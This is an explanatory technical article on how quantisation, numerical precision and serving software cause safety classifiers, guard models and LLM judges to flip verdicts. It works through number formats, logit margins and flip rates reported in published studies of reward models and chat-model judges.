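# How quantisation, numerical precision and serving software affect the verdicts of safety classifiers and LLM judges

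## What is a safety judge, and what is numerical precision?

A safety judge is a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies run safety judges alongside their chatbots to screen what users ask and what the chatbots answer. Researchers use them to assess chatbot replies from safety tests, which may produce far more replies than people can read. A judge's verdict is the label or score it returns for one item.

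A judge consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which a computer can store and multiply using more or fewer bits. Numerical precision is how finely a number format separates nearby values. Operators often lower it because a judge that uses fewer bits is cheaper to run, and they sometimes move a judge to different serving software. Either change can alter the arithmetic slightly, which may change some verdicts.

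### Three kinds of judge

The simplest kind of safety judge is a classifier that reads the text once and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold above which the text counts as unsafe. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) write that most commercial moderation services return one such score for each category of harm. They took the highest category score to get a single verdict from these services.

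A guard model writes its verdict as text. Inan and colleagues at Meta built the original Llama Guard by fine-tuning Llama 2, a general language model with 7 billion weights, on prompts and responses that Meta's testers had labelled. The input lists the categories of forbidden content, gives the conversation, and specifies whether to assess the user or the chatbot. The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe". Each is a single token, the unit of text (a word or a piece of one) that a language model reads and writes, so the first token determines the verdict.

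A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy written by the operator. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model puts its reasoning in one channel and its label in another. A general chat model can also serve as a judge, and its instructions determine whether it reasons first or gives a label immediately.

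The three designs differ greatly in how much computation comes before the verdict. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained all three on the same 127,465 examples and compared them by F1, a measure that combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the judge catches. A classifier with 395 million weights reached 82.90. A model with 1.24 billion weights reached 81.42 when it wrote only the label and 81.35 when it reasoned first. The classifier's lead is weak evidence about the design because its base model was newer. The larger model's two results isolate the effect of reasoning, which did not improve F1 and used roughly a hundred times the classifier's computation. Na also found that regenerating the reasoning changed the majority verdict on only about 5% of inputs, and that the reasoning judge's scores clustered near 0 and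 1, which leaves an operator little room to set a strict threshold.

### From text to verdict

Inan and colleagues illustrate Llama Guard with an exchange in which a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. To judge the reply, software places the exchange in a fixed template with the list of categories and the instructions. A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer. The model turns each integer into a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers, which multiply them by weights and add up the products. The intermediate numbers are called activations.

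At the end the model produces a logit, a raw score, for every token that could come next. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Only two tokens matter here. If m is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe", and every other token has a negligible probability, then

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

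The size of this gap is the margin. With m = 2 the probability of "unsafe" is 0.88, and with m = 0.1 it is 0.52. Under greedy decoding, which always chooses the token with the highest logit, the model outputs "unsafe" in both cases. For the tiger reply, it then writes the category code for criminal planning. It labels the user's question "safe" when given the question alone.

Finally, code turns the generated text into a decision, and it can discard the margin. The wrapper documented on Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page flags an item if the output contains "unsafe" anywhere and passes it otherwise, even if the output is empty or garbled. It returns no score, so an operator cannot tell a confident verdict from a near tie.

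A classifier computes its score without generating text, by multiplying its final activations by one small matrix. A reasoning judge converts activations to logits for every token of its written reasoning, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

### The judge and the judged model

A safety test usually involves two models, the judge and the judged model whose replies it labels, and either can change. A build is one particular combination of weight file, number format and serving software. If M_a(p) is the reply of build a of the judged model to a request p, and J_b is build b of the judge, the verdict is

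J_b(p, M_a(p)).

To measure how precision affects the judge, a researcher stores one set of replies and changes only the judge's precision. Changing only the judged model's precision gives the judge different replies to read, so it tests whether precision alters the judged model's behaviour.

Studies that quantise the judge are easily confused with studies that quantise the model being judged, since both report "safety under quantisation" (quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits). *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) quantised the models being judged, six small chat models, and used other language models to score their replies. The two judges it compared, Gemma 3 12B and Claude Sonnet 4, agreed on 89.9% of items. That figure measures agreement between two different judges, so it does not estimate how often one judge would differ from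 a quantised copy of itself.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that the chat model Qwen2.5-7B refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests at 4 bits, although its accuracy on a medical exam fell by only 1.7%. On another benchmark, HealthBench, each quantised model graded its own replies, so quantisation could affect both the replies and the grading. One model, Med42-8B, appeared to improve by 9.3% at 4 bits, which could reflect better answers or a more lenient grader. The authors suspect the grading and call for a fixed external judge.

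### Number formats

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the range of sizes, and the significand bits set how finely the format separates values within that range. Sources count the significand bits in two ways. *Hawkeye* (2026) counts the 7 bits that BF16 stores, while *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) counts 8, including the leading 1 that ordinary values have but the format does not store. The table shows both counts and the nearest value to 0.70 that each format can hold.

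| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significand bits, stored / with leading 1 | Largest value | 0.70 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 / 24 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.69999999 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 / 8 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.69922 |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 / 11 | 65,504 | 0.70020 |
| FP8, E4M3 | 8 | 4 | 3 / 4 | 448 | 0.6875 |
| FP8, E5M2 | 8 | 5 | 2 / 3 | 57,344 | 0.75 |

Of the two 16-bit formats, BF16 covers the range of FP32 in coarse steps, while FP16 covers a much smaller range in steps eight times finer. Coarse steps matter for judges that return scores because they can make different scores equal. Just below 1, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.0039 apart, so scores of 0.991 and 0.993 both become 0.9922. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes such ties in models that rank search results. Of the two 8-bit layouts, *FP8 Formats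 for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, the correction signals used only in training.

INT8 and INT4 are integer formats with no exponent or significand. INT8 runs from −128 to 127 and INT4 from −8 to 7. To represent fractions, the software multiplies each group of integers by a shared number called a scale.

For example, a layer might have four weights, 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.03. Dividing the largest by 7, the top of the INT4 range, gives a shared scale of 0.1. Dividing each weight by 0.1 and rounding to the nearest integer gives 7, −3, 1 and 0. Dequantisation, which converts these integers back to a wider format, multiplies them by the scale to give 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. The 0.03 has become 0, and −0.33 has lost about a tenth of its size. Storing the results in 16 or 32 bits doesn't recover the original values, because rounding has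 already discarded the differences. If the layer multiplies the four weights by activations that all equal 1, the sum is 0.50 instead of 0.52.

### The 4-bit block formats

MXFP4 and NVFP4 also use shared scales, but their elements are 4-bit floating-point numbers with one sign bit, two exponent bits and one stored significand bit. An element's magnitude can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. In MXFP4, 32 elements share an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, which NVIDIA designed, 16 elements share a scale in FP8 E4M3, and one FP32 number rescales the whole matrix. Including each element's share of the block scale, MXFP4 uses 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per value and NVFP4 uses 4 + 8/16 = 4.5.

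*Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (Darvish Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives a recipe for converting a block of values to MXFP4. The recipe rounds the largest magnitude in the block down to a power of two and divides by 4 to get the scale. It then divides every value by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest value the 4-bit format can represent. The largest magnitude among the four weights above is 0.70. If nothing else in the block is larger, 0.70 rounds down to 0.5 and the scale is 0.5/4 = 0.125. The usual rule for NVFP4 maps the largest magnitude to 6, so the scale is 0.70/6, which rounds to 0.1172 in E4M3 (with the whole-matrix scale set to 1).

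| | Scale | 0.70 | −0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MXFP4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |
| NVFP4 | 0.1172 | 0.703 | −0.352 | 0.117 | 0.059 |

All three rows are "4-bit" versions of the same weights, but each of the three largest weights has a different value in every format. INT4 and MXFP4 both round the smallest weight to zero, and NVFP4 nearly doubles it. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) found that MXFP4 reduced the accuracy of general-purpose Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by about 10% in relative terms. Better rounding methods brought large models in either MXFP4 or NVFP4 back to 98–99% of their FP16 accuracy.

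The same format name can refer to different arithmetic. The MX standard permits conversion recipes other than the one above. *MXCode* (Kolhe, Demirkiran and colleagues, 2026) uses "MXFP4" for a family that includes NVFP4, although version 1.1.0 of the standard, from October 2026, covers only the layout with 32 elements and a power-of-two scale.

### What gets quantised, and when

Weight-only quantisation shrinks the stored weights and leaves the activations at, say, 16 bits. Quantising the activations too lets the chip multiply in the narrow format, which saves computation as well as memory. The shorthand W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. *SliderQuant* (2026) describes quantising both as harder because it is more sensitive to rounding error. Activations contain outliers, some of them about a hundred times the average, and one outlier forces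 a large scale on all its neighbours. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues tested how accurately LLaMA-7B, a general language model, predicts the last word of a passage. Accuracy was 0.736 in FP32, 0.675 with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, and 0.557 with MXFP4 for both.

Post-training quantisation converts a finished model without retraining it, while quantisation-aware training includes the rounding during training so the weights can adapt to it. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) notes that the post-training method needs fewer resources but is more exposed to rounding noise. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues report results for a small image classifier that had an accuracy of 72.2% in FP32. With both weights and activations in MXFP4, its accuracy was 56.7% after plain conversion, 64.8% after a post-training method that uses sample data, and 66.4% after brief retraining with the rounding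 included.

A developer can also train in low precision from the start. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA (2025) trained a 12-billion-weight language model with most of its matrix multiplications in NVFP4. The model scored 62.58% on a general-knowledge test, against 62.62% for a comparable model trained in FP8. NVIDIA ran both evaluations in BF16. A model can therefore be trained in one format and run in another, and "a 4-bit model" may refer to either format.

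### Why operators quantise judges, and what a backend does

A judge that screens live traffic adds a running cost for every message it reads. Storing 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, but only about 3.7 at 4.25 bits. The chip also moves less data for each token, which saves time and energy. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports a memory saving of about 3.5 times relative to FP16, which is a vendor's figure but follows from the bit counts. On phones, a judge can't run at all unless it fits in the available memory, so Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, fitted a guard model into 440 megabytes.

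A backend is the software that runs the model, such as Transformers, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama. It loads the weight file, tokenises the input, carries out the multiplications with routines written for the particular chip, picks each token and returns the text. It may also apply the chat template. According to OpenAI, vLLM adds the format that gpt-oss-safeguard expects whenever a request arrives as chat messages. A backend that applied a different template would give the judge different tokens, even at the same numerical precision. The multiplication routines can also differ when the tokens and weights are identical. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that two routines can both comply with the MX standard and return different bits for the same inputs.

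## Why does a small numerical change flip some verdicts and not others?

A numerical change flips a verdict when it changes which of two competing labels has the higher logit. Rounding usually shifts the logits only slightly, so the verdicts that flip are mostly those where the two logits were already close. The shift can come from the order in which a chip adds numbers or from rounding the weights.

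### The order of addition

In BF16, unlike in ordinary arithmetic, the order of addition can change the result. For example, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. BF16 has 8 significand bits, so it can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. The sum 257 is halfway between 256 and 258, and is rounded to 256 under the usual rule for ties because the last significand bit of 256 is 0. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again for the same reason. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and BF16 can represent 256 + 2 exactly.

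Each number that a language model's layer outputs is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and rounding makes the result depend on the order in which they are added. A chip splits the sum among many processing units and then combines the partial sums, and different routines split it differently. Chips usually keep the running totals in FP32, which has much finer steps than BF16, but the order still matters. For example, in FP32 (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 gives 16,777,216, while 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) gives 16,777,218. When the routine then rounds its total to BF16, two totals that differ only in the last FP32 bit can round to neighbouring BF16 values. The result can therefore change with the chip, the routine or the number of requests that a server processes together. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) attributes some of the drift between runs of a decision model to the last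 of these.

Weight quantisation causes larger errors than rounding to BF16. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%, while rounding the weights in the earlier INT4 example changed their sum by about 4%. The error in the weights is also the same in every run of a given 4-bit judge, whereas the order of addition may vary between runs.

### From rounding errors to logits

Each layer adds its output to a list of running totals, called the residual stream, and passes the list on. An error in layer 3 is therefore part of the input to layer 4, which multiplies it by its weights and adds new rounding errors. Some errors cancel and others grow, and by the last layer nearly every logit has changed.

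How far the logits move depends on the text as well as the number format. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 3-bit and 4-bit methods on general language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Across 50 pairs of methods, the two methods' errors on the same texts had an average correlation of 0.82, so a text that one method handles badly usually causes large errors in other methods too. The size of the numbers in the full-precision model's residual stream helped to predict which texts would do this.

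Where the error occurs in the model also matters. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compressed Laya, a decision model with 421 million weights that reads a text and a question and gives a probability for each of several named options in one pass. Laya works much like a classifier-type judge, although it does tasks such as routing support tickets and labelling sentiment. When they rounded one of its 28 layers at a time to 3 bits, the four layers that changed the most decisions were all among the first eight, where an error has more layers to pass through, and the four that changed the fewest were near the end.

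A single kind of matrix can also account for most of the changed verdicts. Khan and Tiwari ran Laya in a PyTorch mode that converts both weights and activations to INT8, and 30.1% of its decisions changed. Leaving one matrix in each layer at FP32 reduced that to 2.9%. They suspect that outliers in the activations entering that matrix caused the changes, but they did not inspect the activations. Rounding only the weights to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each output channel, changed 0.5% of decisions, so the number of bits alone is a poor guide to how far the logits will move.

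### The flip condition

Suppose a judge's winning label has a logit that exceeds its rival's by a margin m. A change of precision adds an error e₁ to the winner's logit and e₂ to the rival's. The new margin is

m + e₁ − e₂,

so the verdict flips if e₂ − e₁ is greater than m. If both errors are smaller than m/2 in size, their difference can't reach m and the verdict can't flip. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, prove the same result for any number of options: the top choice stays the same as long as no option's score moves by half the margin or more.

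For example, a judge might give "safe" a logit of 4.10 and "unsafe" a logit of 4.02. The margin is 0.08, so errors below 0.04 in each logit cannot flip the verdict. The table shows how errors of 0.05 can affect it.

| Error in "safe" | Error in "unsafe" | New logits | New margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.05 | 4.15 and 4.07 | 0.08 | safe |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | 4.05 and 3.97 | 0.08 | safe |
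| +0.05 | −0.05 | 4.15 and 3.97 | 0.18 | safe |
| −0.05 | +0.05 | 4.05 and 4.07 | −0.02 | unsafe |

Only one of the four combinations flips the verdict, because errors that move both logits the same way cancel. The verdict cannot change if each logit moves by less than half the margin, and a larger movement can change it but won't always. With a margin of 6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.998 for "safe", at least one logit would have to move by 3 or more before the verdict could change.

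When a classifier compares one score with a threshold, a small numerical change is more likely to flip the verdict if the score is close to the threshold. If an operator flags only items that score above 0.90, an item at 0.905 is close to flipping, even though 0.905 looks like a confident score. Because the threshold is fixed, the verdict stays the same if the error in the score is smaller than the distance between the score and the threshold.

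Rounding to BF16 can also remove the margin entirely. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.031 apart. Logits of 4.10 and 4.02 become 4.094 and 4.031, which reduces the margin from 0.08 to 0.0625. Logits of 4.04 and 4.02 both become 4.031, so the backend's tie-breaking rule determines the verdict. The steps are coarser for larger logits. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found steps of 0.0625 to 0.25 in the logits of 19 general language models. The two leading tokens tied exactly at a median of 1.16% of text positions, and at 6.21% in the worst case. These were ordinary next tokens, so the rate for a judge's verdicts could be higher or lower.

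### From one margin to a flip rate

The same condition gives a rough formula for how many verdicts will flip. Suppose that quantisation shifts every margin by 0.2, downwards for half of the items and upwards for the rest. A verdict flips only if its margin was below 0.2 and the shift was downwards. Felicio gives the general version. If ρ is the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of items per unit of margin, then

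flip rate ≈ ρ × (average size of the shift) / 2.

The formula assumes that shifts are small, go up as often as down, and do not depend on the margin. Felicio tested whether shifts go up as often as down, using 372 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of language models. At positions with small margins, the median share of downward shifts was 50.4%. Standard compression methods also moved the margins about as much as random noise of the same overall strength, which suggests that these methods do not favour shifts towards a flip.

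The density ρ depends on the data. Khan and Tiwari measured Laya's margins on familiar tasks, meaning the kinds it had trained on, and on 800 questions from public knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. The median margin was 5.7 on the familiar tasks, where 4% of items had a margin below 1, and 0.7 on the public questions, where 59% did. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, with one scale for each group of 32, changed 4.3% of decisions on the familiar tasks and 21.4% on the public questions. Switching from FP32 to BF16 changed 0.2% and 2.2%, respectively.

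The share of small margins differs about fifteenfold between the two sets, but the flip rate at 4 bits differs only fivefold. One likely reason is that 4-bit noise is large enough to flip items with margins well above 1, where the formula no longer holds. The public questions are also an extreme case, since Laya answered only 37% of them correctly. Even so, an operator who compares two builds of a safety judge on text like its training data may see far fewer flips than the same change would cause on a new policy or an unfamiliar kind of conversation.

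Another way to predict flips is to measure how much the probabilities change. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0.1 if a judge's probability of "unsafe" goes from 0.6 to 0.5. Felicio found that the share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 across 802 copies of the 19 models. For weight rounding in Laya, the median ratio was 0.92 on familiar tasks but 1.83 on the public questions, so total variation underestimated flips on the data where most of them happened.

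### Tests of the margin account

The idea that answers change where the margin is low appeared earlier in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which used it to explain why quantisation changed many of chat models' answers to multiple-choice questions but barely changed their accuracy. The models had smaller margins on questions they got wrong, so wrong answers changed more often than right ones. Some of the wrong answers became correct, which roughly offset the correct answers that became wrong.

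Khan and Tiwari tested the idea more directly by measuring how well Laya's FP32 margin predicts which items later flip. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped item has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 across all their compression methods, and the lowest value came from deleting parts of the model, not from rounding. The table gives their results for weight rounding on the 1,494 synthetic test items. It also shows the straight line they fitted to the margins before and after rounding, and how widely individual items scattered around that line.

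| Weight rounding | Slope | Offset | Scatter (standard deviation) | Decisions changed | AUROC of FP32 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5% | 0.99 |
| 6-bit | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5% | 0.98 |
| 5-bit | 1.01 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9% | 0.97 |
| 4-bit | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4% | 0.91 |
| 3-bit | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3% | 0.78 |

The margin predicts flips best when the rounding is mild. As rounding scatters the scores more widely, verdicts with wide margins can flip too, and the margin becomes a weaker predictor of which ones will.

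Larger studies of chat models also show that uncertain answers flip more often than confident ones. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantised versions of 10 chat models on questions that measure social bias. Up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased, even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. The paper measured uncertainty by entropy, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means it is spread evenly. Responses above 0.66 changed 10–20% of the time, while on most datasets fewer than 2% of those below 0.33 changed. For a judge with two labels, these cut-offs correspond to margins of about 1.6 and 2.7 respectively.

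The correlation between uncertainty and flips could have another cause, such as unusual wording. Hua and colleagues addressed this by training models to be less certain before quantising them. More of the responses then flipped, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone. They found no consistent advantage for larger models.

Entropy and margin can disagree when there are many options. *Precision on Demand* (2026), which concerns a small model solving maths problems, gives the example of two tokens that share most of the probability, so that the margin is tiny but the entropy is only moderate. This can't happen with a judge that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", because with two labels the margin determines the entropy.

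Margins may also explain why some safety behaviour seems unaffected by quantisation. *QuantiBias* (2026) found that chat models kept refusing overtly harmful requests at lower precision, but their open-ended answers became more biased. It attributes the difference to wide margins on the refusals, which alignment training reinforces directly, and narrow margins on the open-ended answers. If safety judges behave the same way, a test set full of blatant examples will show few flips, most of them on borderline items.

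The evidence closest to safety judges is more mixed. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studied reward models, which score chatbot replies for use in training. It divided each comparison's margin by the typical size of the quantisation noise in that model. In all 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 88.9% of flips had a margin less than twice the noise. The same analysis worked less well on three chat models acting as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B at 4 bits, 37.6% of verdicts flipped, compared with the 23.6% predicted by assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. Verdicts flipped even at margins of three to five times the noise, where a bell curve predicts almost no flips.

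One possible explanation is that the noise is much larger on some items than on others, as Chang and colleagues found for general language models. A single average would then understate the risk on the worst items. Whatever the cause, a wide margin is a weaker guarantee of a stable verdict for a chat model acting as a judge than for a reward model. Low average flip rates are also weak evidence about deliberately chosen inputs. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found inputs on which BF16 and FP16 runs of the same chat model diverge.

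### Do margins shrink, or do they only get noisier?

Researchers disagree about how quantisation changes margins on average. *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Khan, Tiwari, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) proposes that it shrinks them roughly in proportion. In this account, a margin m becomes about c × m + b, with c usually below 1, and this formula predicts the flip rates of 16 language models.

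Shrinkage makes a verdict easier for noise to flip, but can't flip it alone, since multiplying a positive margin by a positive number leaves it positive. If c is 0.5, a margin of 2 becomes 1, and a downward push of 1.2 is then enough to flip the verdict. A negative offset b can by itself flip a verdict, and does so whenever the positive margin is too small to outweigh it.

In Laya, Khan and Tiwari found almost no shrinkage. The slopes for weight rounding were between 0.95 and 1.01, and the main changes were a growing downward offset and much more scatter. This is limited evidence against Wu and colleagues, for two reasons. Khan and Tiwari stored probabilities to four decimal places, which caps the margin at about 9.2, so shrinkage among larger margins would not show. Many of their questions also had up to twelve options. Noise can raise the score of any rival option, and the strongest rival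 after rounding tends to be one whose score rose, which could produce part of the downward offset. A judge with two labels has only one rival option, so it may not have the same offset.

Other studies point towards noise. Hua and colleagues found that the overall spread of uncertainty stayed much the same after quantisation, whereas general shrinkage would have made models less certain overall. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) treats the effect on AI agents (models that carry out tasks by calling software tools) as noise with an average near zero. Its quantised agents mostly repeated, more often, mistakes that the original agents occasionally made, and only 0.18% of the mistakes were new. This fits the margin account, in which a flipped choice goes to the option that was already a close second. Felicio's even split between upward and downward shifts is weaker evidence for noise than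 it seems, because it comes from positions with small margins, where shrinkage would barely move anything.

Added noise therefore explains most flips from weight rounding without assuming shrinkage, though Wu and colleagues' result could still hold for particular models. An operator can check by plotting the margins from two builds of the same judge against each other. Under both explanations, items with small margins are at the greatest risk, so the disagreement has little effect on which items deserve attention.

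### Why reasoning judges are different

A guard model that writes only a label has one margin that matters, while a reasoning judge has a margin at every token of its reasoning. If quantisation changed each token with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, the chance that none of 238 tokens changed would be 0.99^238, or about 9%.

After the first token that differs, the two builds continue from different text. Many such changes are harmless, such as a comma in place of "and", but others can change the reasoning. If one build writes "the user is asking for" and the other writes "the user is asking about", the first might go on to discuss intent to cause harm and the second a request for information. From then on, the builds differ mostly because of the text they have written, however small the original rounding error was. *Precision on Demand* makes a similar point about mathematical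 reasoning, where a changed number or operator alters the answer directly.

Different reasoning does not always lead to a different verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard model that reads text and images and writes about 238 tokens per verdict. Na generated its reasoning five times for each input, using random sampling at a moderate temperature. Any two runs disagreed on the verdict for 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of image inputs, on average. The reasoning often seems to justify a verdict that the input had already determined.

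Those figures show that a judge can write very different reasoning and still usually reach the same verdict, so comparing the reasoning of two builds word for word would greatly exaggerate their disagreement. They don't estimate the effect of quantisation, because random sampling can produce entirely new reasoning without changing the weights. Quantisation changes the weights, but a quantised judge under greedy decoding may keep much of the original text.

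The probability of the final label is little help in finding the unstable items. As in Na's earlier study, the reasoning guard's scores clustered at the extremes, with 99.8% of them at zero or one. By the time the guard writes its label, its reasoning has usually made the conclusion obvious, so the score measures how well the label fits that particular argument. The probability that the judge will call an input unsafe is an average over all the arguments it might write:

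P(unsafe) = sum over arguments c of P(c) × P(unsafe given c).

If 70% of the possible arguments end in "unsafe" and 30% in "safe", every run can return a score near one or near zero, and none will return 0.7. Na's figures suggest that this happens. Only 0.2% of scores fell between the extremes, yet 2.5% of pairs of text verdicts disagreed. Unless the two figures come from very different inputs, most of those disagreements were between runs that both had scores near one or zero.

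Longer reasoning gives two builds more tokens at which to diverge, and it doesn't appear to make verdicts more accurate. The correlation between reasoning length and verdict correctness was −0.03. Na did not test whether longer reasoning makes verdicts less stable, so that is an inference from the number of tokens.

Na also built ResponseGuard, a guard with about 2 billion weights that returns a score in one pass without generating text. Its scores spread over the whole range and help show how uncertain it is. Its error rate was 17.2% on all inputs but 5.5% on the half where it was most confident. Flips tend to occur on the same items as errors. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, compression changed, on average, 11.5% of the decisions that Laya had got wrong and 1.7% of those it had got right.

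## How often does quantising a judge change its verdicts?

Quantising to 4 bits flipped between 1% and 12% of reward models' verdicts, and between 5% and 38% of the verdicts of general chat models acting as judges. These figures come from a single paper, and nobody appears to have published a flip rate for a guard model. Red Hat and Meta have published average scores for quantised versions of Llama Guard, but these give only a lower bound on the share of verdicts that changed.

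### Why accuracy can hide flips

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) compared 16-bit chat models with quantised copies and called an answer a "flip" if it changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In one test, a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B scored 0.78 points lower than the 16-bit original on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but 5.65% of its answers had flipped. A similar measure, label loyalty, already existed for compressed copies of BERT, an older language model.

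Both numbers come from the same two counts. If h is the share of items that change from right to wrong (harmful flips) and b is the share that change from wrong to right (helpful flips), then

change in accuracy = b − h

flip rate = b + h.

For Llama 2 70B, h is about 3.2% and b is about 2.4%. The flip rate is always at least as large as the change in accuracy, and many answers can flip while accuracy stays the same.

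The paper's definition leaves out answers that change from one wrong option to another. Including them raises the rate for Llama 2 70B from 5.65% to 8.08%. For a judge that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe", both ways of counting give the same rate, because each item has only one wrong verdict.

Flip rates also depend on the task. The same 4-bit format flipped 5.7–10.9% of answers on MMLU across five chat models, but only 3.8–6.7% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. It flipped about 18% of answers from two versions of Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of maths problems that models solve by writing out several steps. Reasoning judges also write many tokens before giving a verdict, so their flip rates may be closer to those on GSM8K than to those on MMLU.

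### Reward models at 4 bits

*The Vulnerability Window* contains the most detailed tests of quantised judges. Most of the tests are on reward models, which return a single score, as classifier-type safety judges do, but rate a reply's overall quality rather than its safety. Six of the models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and have between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Two more are from the GRM family, whose developers used a different training method.

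The main test set is RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of replies with a known better reply in each. If a model gives the better reply a score of s_a and the worse one a score of s_b, its margin is

m = s_a − s_b,

and its verdict is right if m is positive. A flip is a pair for which m has a different sign in BF16 and at 4 bits.

The paper tested four ways of rounding weights to 4 bits, all of which leave the activations at 16 bits. INT4 round-to-nearest is the method from the earlier worked example, with one scale for each group of 128 weights. GPTQ also produces 4-bit integers, but it uses sample text to adjust the weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original. NF4 and FP4 are formats in bitsandbytes, a widely used quantisation library. NF4 spaces its 16 values to suit the usual distribution of weights. FP4 is the library's default 4-bit format.

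| Skywork model | BF16 accuracy | NF4 flips | FP4 flips | INT4 flips | GPTQ flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 87.5% | 6.8% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.4% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.1% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

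Judge size makes the largest difference here. The smallest model flips about six to nine times as many verdicts as the largest, while the worst method flips about 1.5 to 2.3 times as many as the best on the same model. Over this range of sizes, the paper's own figures don't support its claim that the choice of method matters more than the choice of model. The two GRM models, with 2 and 3 billion weights, had flip rates of 2.7–5.0%, similar to those of Skywork models of about the same size.

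Larger reward models change their verdicts less often because their margins are wider relative to the quantisation noise. Among the Qwen3-based models quantised to NF4, the noise was 34% as large as the typical spread of margins in the model with 0.6 billion weights and 10% in the model with 8 billion.

A quantisation method that preserves a layer's output well can still change many verdicts. In the layers of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers checked, GPTQ's output error was about a third of round-to-nearest's, but GPTQ flipped 9.2% of the verdicts, compared with 7.0% for round-to-nearest. GPTQ minimises the error in each layer's output without accounting for which verdicts are close to flipping.

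Flips were also more common on difficult items. Flip rates were in the low single digits on ordinary chat but reached 12–13% on the parts of RewardBench where the worse reply imitates a good one. An average over a mixed test set can therefore be far below the rate on difficult items.

### The case of Llama-3.2-1B

Quantising Llama-3.2-1B to NF4 lowered its accuracy from 88.41% to 88.38%, a difference of one pair out of 2,985. But it changed 119 verdicts (3.99%), 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

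As with the chat models' multiple-choice answers, wrong verdicts were less stable than right ones. Quantisation flipped 2.3% of the about 2,639 correct verdicts and 17% of the 346 incorrect ones, or about 60 flips in each group.

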